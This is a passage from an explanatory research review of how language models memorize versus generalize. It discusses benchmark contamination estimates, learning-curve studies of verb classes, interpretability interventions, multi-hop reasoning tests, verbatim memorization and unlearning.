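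The ERNIE results show how much the last condition matters. Of the GSM8K problems that ERNIE recited, it answered about 92% correctly. If it would have solved 86.5% of them without the leak, as it did with the problems it never recited, the exposure effect on its overall GSM8K score is about 5 points. If it would have solved only 70%, the effect is about 18 points. Each 10-point error in the assumed accuracy changes the estimate by 8 points. ERNIE's accuracy on new problems of matched difficulty, such as those in GSM1k, would therefore be a better basis for an estimate than an effect measured in a different model.

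## Using learning curves and internal mechanisms as evidence

Besides testing a model's answers, researchers can track how its behaviour changes during training, or examine the finished model's internal computations as it answers. Learning curves require checkpoints from different stages of training, while the final weights are enough to study internal mechanisms. Neither method strictly requires the training text, so both could in principle help when the training data is unknown.

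### Whether models learn classes of verbs before single verbs

A model that starts by storing examples should learn how particular words are used before it learns general patterns, while one that starts by generalizing should do the reverse. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested this on a version of GPT-2 small, an early language model, that has 450 published checkpoints.

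They compared 35 verbs of giving, such as "give" and "sell", with 36 verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk". Verbs of both classes can come before "to the", but different nouns tend to follow. People give things to the public and go to the airport. Jian and Manning cut real sentences off after "to the", recorded the model's probabilities for the next token, and averaged them over all the sentences with the same verb. To see how much two verbs differed, they compared their averages *P* and *Q* with a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It uses the even mixture of the two, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

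$$\text{divergence} = H(M) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(Q)$$

*H* is the entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. The divergence is 0 if two verbs lead to identical predictions, and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 if one always leads to "public" and the other always to "airport".

Early in training, the model made nearly the same predictions for every verb. The two classes then separated about 50 steps before verbs within a class began to differ. For another pair of classes, verbs like "speak" and verbs like "spray", both changes began at the same time. In further tests on sentence structure, patterns also applied to whole classes of words as soon as they appeared. Jian and Manning concluded that the model learns abstractions first.

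They also tried a baseline that only counts which words occur near each verb in the training text. Differences between individual verbs appeared before clear verb classes did, so the text alone didn't seem to explain GPT-2's behaviour.

### Why a pure memorizer can show the same order

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, argue that the order of these changes is poor evidence of abstraction. They simulated learners that estimate each verb's distribution only from that verb's own observations. These learners have no representation of classes, and nothing they learn about "give" affects "sell". Houghton and Kapatsinski then applied two explicit criteria based on Jian and Manning's measures:

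- The classes have separated when at least 10% of verbs pass a rank test, which checks whether a verb's divergences from the other class are reliably larger than those from its own class.
- Single verbs have separated when the average divergence within classes stays above 0.01 for three checks in a row.

The class criterion depends only on which divergences are larger, whereas the criterion for single verbs requires the divergence to reach a fixed size. Suppose that early in training the average divergence is 0.001 within a class and 0.002 between classes. If the verbs follow this pattern consistently, the rank test can already detect the classes, but 0.001 is only a tenth of the threshold for single verbs. The classes therefore seem to emerge first, even though differences between single verbs already exist too.

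The simplest simulated learner has no noise at all. It moves smoothly from giving every word the same probability to knowing each verb's true distribution *P*ᵥ:

$$\hat{P}_v(\alpha) = (1-\alpha) \times \text{Uniform} + \alpha \times P_v$$

Here α goes from 0 at the start of learning to 1 at the end. All the divergences start at zero and grow together, so the ranking appears almost immediately, while the threshold takes longer to reach. The classes separated first in 85% of 5,400 simulated runs, and single verbs separated first in 12%. In the other 3%, the learner met neither criterion. The exceptions came mostly from settings where the classes differed little and verbs within a class differed a lot. The 85% depends on which settings Houghton and Kapatsinski chose to simulate, so it isn't an estimate of how often this would happen with real text.

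Their second learner counts the words it observes after each verb and smooths the counts:

$$\hat{P}_v(t) = \frac{\text{count}(t) + k}{n + kV}$$

*V* is the size of the vocabulary (1,000 words in the simulations), *n* is the number of observations, and *k* controls the smoothing. Suppose the learner has seen "go" once, followed by "airport". With *k* at 0.001, it gives "airport" a probability of about 50%. With *k* at 1, it gives "airport" only about 0.2%, twice the starting value. A low *k* therefore makes individual verbs look different after a few observations, just because their first examples happened to differ. The table shows the percentage of runs with each order.

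| *k* | Classes first | Single verbs first | Both at once | Neither detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 2.4 |
| 1.0 | 70.3 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 2.8 |

The learner is a pure memorizer in every row, yet changing *k* alone can reverse the usual order. GPT-2 may still learn abstractions first, as Houghton and Kapatsinski acknowledge, but a memorizer that reacts slowly to each observation would produce the same curves.

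Their simulations used artificial distributions, so the objection may not apply to real text. Jian and Manning's counting baseline used real text and a *k* of 0.5, but its vocabulary was far larger, so the table doesn't predict how that baseline should behave. Rerunning it with several values of *k* would test the objection more directly. Jian and Manning also found that different constructions appeared suddenly and in the same order in three training runs, which they consider hard to explain by gradual memorization. They concede that the order could reflect each construction's frequency.

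### Models that switch between familiar labels and the prompt

Both sides of this dispute look for the point at which a model starts to behave in a certain way, but some behaviour comes and goes. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3 models throughout pretraining on prompts where a familiar pattern suggests one answer but the task requires another.

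In one test, the prompt gives example film reviews with reversed labels, so that "a great movie" is negative and "terrible film" is positive. The model then has to label a new, favorable review. It will label the review negative if it follows the examples, or positive if it relies on the associations it learned in pretraining.

Across eight sets of reviews and other texts, the models often switched back and forth between the two behaviours from checkpoint to checkpoint. On one set of film reviews, small models consistently used the familiar labels, while large models often followed the prompt. Accuracy was stable when the examples had their correct labels, so the switching wasn't just noise that affects every test.

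The swing was even clearer on a test with arithmetic problems, where the answers to the examples are 1, 2 and 3 and the model has to solve the next problem rather than continue the pattern with 4. The accuracy of OLMo 3 32B was 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues suggest that general mechanisms compete with simpler ones for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which prevail. They found that one more training step changed almost nothing, and that averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

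Wen and colleagues call the familiar labels memorized patterns, but a model can apply these labels to reviews it has never seen, so using them doesn't require recalling a particular text. The label test mainly compares generalization from pretraining with generalization from the prompt. It still matters for anyone who uses altered questions to detect memorization, because a model that gives the old answer to a changed brainteaser might have solved the changed version at a slightly earlier checkpoint. Outsiders can usually test only the version that the developer released.

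### Replacing Texas with California

Researchers with access to a finished model's internal activity can test how it arrives at an answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose training data is not public, using the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how they affected each other. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin".

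To test whether the Texas features affected the answer, the researchers suppressed them and activated California features instead. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step. If it had stored the question and answer as a unit, or had only associated Dallas with Austin, replacing Texas with California should not have led to California's capital. The step from state to capital also worked for California, which the prompt didn't mention, so it is probably a procedure that works for many states.

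Later work found similar steps in other models:

- In *MicroLens* (2026), the same replacement at the word "Dallas" made Gemma 3 4B answer "Sacramento". At another point in the computation, it made the model name a state instead of a capital, so the result depends on where researchers intervene.
- *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a test with 100 such questions about states and countries. An automated method found the intermediate step in 97 of them. Suppressing the step made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely.
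- In *ADAG* (2026), an intervention on a group of features labelled "Dallas Texas" in Llama 3.1 8B left "Austin" as the most likely answer, at 52.7%. Interventions on several other groups left it at 94% to 97%.

The Llama result has at least two possible explanations. The group may have included only part of the model's representation of Texas, or the model may also have directly associated Dallas with Austin. An answer can depend on both an intermediate step and a shortcut.

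None of these interventions shows whether the answer was also in the training text. Many web pages mention Dallas, Texas and Austin together, and some may answer this question. A model could have trained on those pages and still compute the answer through Texas. At most, the experiment supports the claim that the model recalled two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, and used a general procedure to combine them.

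Biderman and colleagues distinguish explaining why a finished model gave a particular output from explaining why training led to that behaviour. They point out that most work on internal mechanisms studies one model, often at one checkpoint, so it is usually unclear whether another training run would produce the same mechanism. With open weights, outsiders can also estimate term frequencies or compute influence scores, but those methods don't show which steps led to an answer.

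For a mathematics problem, changing a model's internal representations could provide evidence that altering the question can't. Suppose researchers could replace Qwen's internal representation of the exponent 24 with that of 36 while leaving the wording of the MATH-500 problem unchanged. The correct answer for 2^36 is 8, because 36 has eight divisors above 1. If the model then answered 8, it probably computed its answer to the original problem too. If it still answered 7, it may have recalled the answer from the wording, although the replacement might also have missed part of the representation. Asking the model about 2^36 directly would show only that it can solve that version.

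### Questions whose subject and answer never appear together

When the training text is unknown, researchers can choose questions whose answers a model is unlikely to have seen next to their subjects. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) did this for two-step questions in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* An example of a two-step question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intermediate step is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, so a model could answer correctly by associating her name with the United States, without knowing when she was born.

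The researchers started with about 100,000 questions built from pairs of known facts. Most of the models had closed training data, so the researchers combined six public corpora into a stand-in with about 4.8 billion documents. They removed every question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document under any of their listed names, which left 7,232 questions. This filter would remove the Dallas question.

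When they tested a model, they also excluded questions it could answer with the subject removed, since it might be guessing. They excluded answers in which the model wrote out the intermediate step, because they wanted to know whether it could take that step internally. They then calculated how often a model answered a two-step question correctly when it knew both separate facts.

Even the best of the 41 models did poorly, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet answering 8.4% of these questions correctly and GPT-4o answering 7.6%. GPT-4o answered 92.8% correctly when it could write out its reasoning, so it had the necessary facts but usually couldn't combine them internally.

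The averages hide a large difference between types of question:

| Intermediate step | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| A year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

About 96% of the questions involve a year, which explains the low overall scores. Only 166 have a country as the intermediate step, so the high scores come from a small sample. Yang and colleagues used Google Search to extend the check for these questions to the whole web and still found strong performance. They also found that a Mistral model more often formed an internal representation of the intermediate answer when it was a country than when it was a year, which fits the results in the table.

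To find out how much the precautions mattered, Yang and colleagues built a second set with almost the same mix of question types but without the precautions. On average, the models' success rate was about three times as high on this set. The second set included questions whose subject and answer appear together, questions that a model could guess, and answers that contained the intermediate step, so the threefold difference is the combined effect of all the precautions. The filter for shared documents may account for only part of it.

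The filtered questions may also be harder because subjects that never appear in the same document as a famous answer are probably more obscure on average. Counting only questions for which the model can recall both facts reduces this problem, but a fact that the model can barely recall may still be harder to use as a step in a longer computation.

For OLMo 7B, Yang and colleagues could check the actual training sequences instead of a stand-in. They found 110 usable two-step questions for which the model knew both facts at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. At some point it answered 13 of them correctly, and in 12 cases it had learned the separate facts first. The subject and answer never appeared together in any training sequence, apart from any names or translations the search missed. This is about as close as anyone has come to showing that a model combined facts from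 ordinary pretraining text rather than recalling the combination, though a model of this size did so rarely.

### How verbatim recall relies on general language ability

Interventions can also show what a model does when it reproduces text it trained on. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training pairs of Pythia models from the same checkpoint on the same data, except that one model in each pair also trained repeatedly on inserted passages. The passages came from web pages published after the original training data was collected.

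The main comparison covered about 2,000 tokens from sequences that a 160-million-parameter model had memorized. Its partner model, which had never trained on these sequences, predicted about 25% of the tokens correctly from the preceding text, so getting those tokens right didn't require memorizing the sequences.

For the remaining tokens, Huang and colleagues copied internal states from the model that had memorized the passages into the one that hadn't. This could make the second model produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never the next four. They found no single internal state that contained the whole passage.

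They then tested how much of the work the second model's own weights could do. Each layer of these models contains components that transform the internal state. They copied either the input or the output of one component from the first model. If they copied only the input, the second model had to compute the output with weights that had never trained on the passage. The share of the effect that remained was:

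$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

The three values of *p* are the rates at which the second model produced the memorized token when the researchers copied the component's input, its output, or neither. They also copied some surrounding states in all three cases. For example, if the rates were 45%, 60% and 20%, *R* would be 25/40, or about 63%. In most layers, *R* was above 50%. In a few lower layers it was around 30%, which suggests that those layers contain more of what is specific to the memorized text.

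Other results suggest that general language ability helps with memorization. Later pretraining checkpoints memorized longer stretches of the inserted passages than earlier ones. Passages were usually harder to memorize when their tokens were shuffled. After a single exposure, a model with 6.9 billion weights could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of a normal passage, even with smaller training batches than in the original pretraining.

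Huang and colleagues conclude that verbatim memorization is intertwined with a model's general abilities. This is convincing for the models they studied, though most of their experiments used models with at most 2.8 billion weights. An output that draws on general abilities can still be memorized. They compared pairs of models with nearly the same general abilities, and only the model in each pair that had trained on the passages could reproduce them.

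The finding also makes it harder to remove a text from a finished model. If removal worked, researchers could avoid retraining and simply test whether an answer survives without the text. Huang and colleagues tested several methods meant to make a model forget a passage. After two of them, the original prompt still produced the full continuation for 22% of passages, and slightly changed prompts raised this to 56%. A model that stops giving an answer after such a procedure may therefore still give it in response to other prompts. These methods also make models worse in general, so the loss may not be specific to the text.

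### Whether recall and abstraction are separable

Houghton and Kapatsinski raise a more basic objection to asking whether knowledge of a verb class or of individual verbs comes first. Language models have distributed representations, in which many weights contribute to each item and each weight contributes to many items. Knowing how people use "give" includes knowing what it shares with "sell" and how both differ from "go". On this view, a model's knowledge of the class is part of what it has learned about each verb and isn't stored separately.

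An invented example shows why it is hard to divide such a representation. Suppose a model represents "give" as (5, 1) and "sell" as (5, 3). We could treat their average, (5, 2), as the representation of the class, which puts the second number of "give" 1 below the average. If the class also includes "grant", represented as (5, 8), the average becomes (5, 4) and "give" is 3 below it. The part that seems specific to "give" has changed even though the model still represents the word as (5, 1).

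This is a strong argument against dividing a model's weights into memorized facts and general rules. It is weaker against definitions based on what would happen if the training data were different, because an answer can depend on one document even if no weight is devoted to that document. Researchers can also test whether a model handles new cases correctly without knowing how it represents the old ones. The distinction can therefore be useful even if the mechanisms overlap, since researchers can still measure how much an answer depends on a text.

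With artificial data, researchers can also calculate how well a model could predict the data by generalization alone. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small models on six-token strings from a grammar that allows 2 million of them. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly, but nothing about which strings were in its training data, should give each string a probability of 1 in 2 million, or about 20.9 bits. If a model needs fewer bits than that for the training strings, it must have learned something about those particular strings.

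At first, the models improved equally on training strings and new ones. The larger models later went below 20.9 bits on the training strings and got worse on the new ones. Wang and colleagues describe the change from generalization to memorization as gradual. The grammar gives them a fixed point of comparison that real text lacks.

However, the early improvement on new strings isn't conclusive evidence of abstraction. A learner that only counted which token follows which could probably predict them too, since their pairs of adjacent tokens are likely to occur in the training strings. A stricter test would require a model to apply something it learned about one item to another.

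Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, ran such a test by adding facts about eight invented things to the training data of Pythia and OLMo 2 models. The things formed groups and subgroups, which the models could discover only from the properties that members shared. One further property appeared with only one member of a subgroup. The researchers then measured three probabilities:

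- For recall, they measured the probability of the property for the thing it had appeared with.
- For generalization, they measured the probability of the same property for the other member of the subgroup, which had never appeared with it.
- For comparison, they measured the probability, for that same other member, of properties that had appeared only with things outside the subgroup.

The models assigned the highest probability to the first and the lowest to the third. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training data, the difference between the second and third disappeared. Learners that store facts about each thing separately, like those Houghton and Kapatsinski simulated, would not be expected to show this difference.

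With the same amount of data, larger models learned the stated facts faster but generalized less within the groups. Recall and generalization can therefore change in opposite directions. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models can memorize each fact so quickly that they have less need to learn the groups. The experiment had only eight things and a short training period, so it doesn't show that larger models generalize less in ordinary pretraining.

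The distinction also helps predict how training data affects behaviour. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, taught a rule to 530 people and to transformers, the type of model used for language. They varied how diverse and how repetitive the training examples were, then tested whether learners applied the rule to new cases or recalled earlier ones. People and models responded very similarly to these changes.
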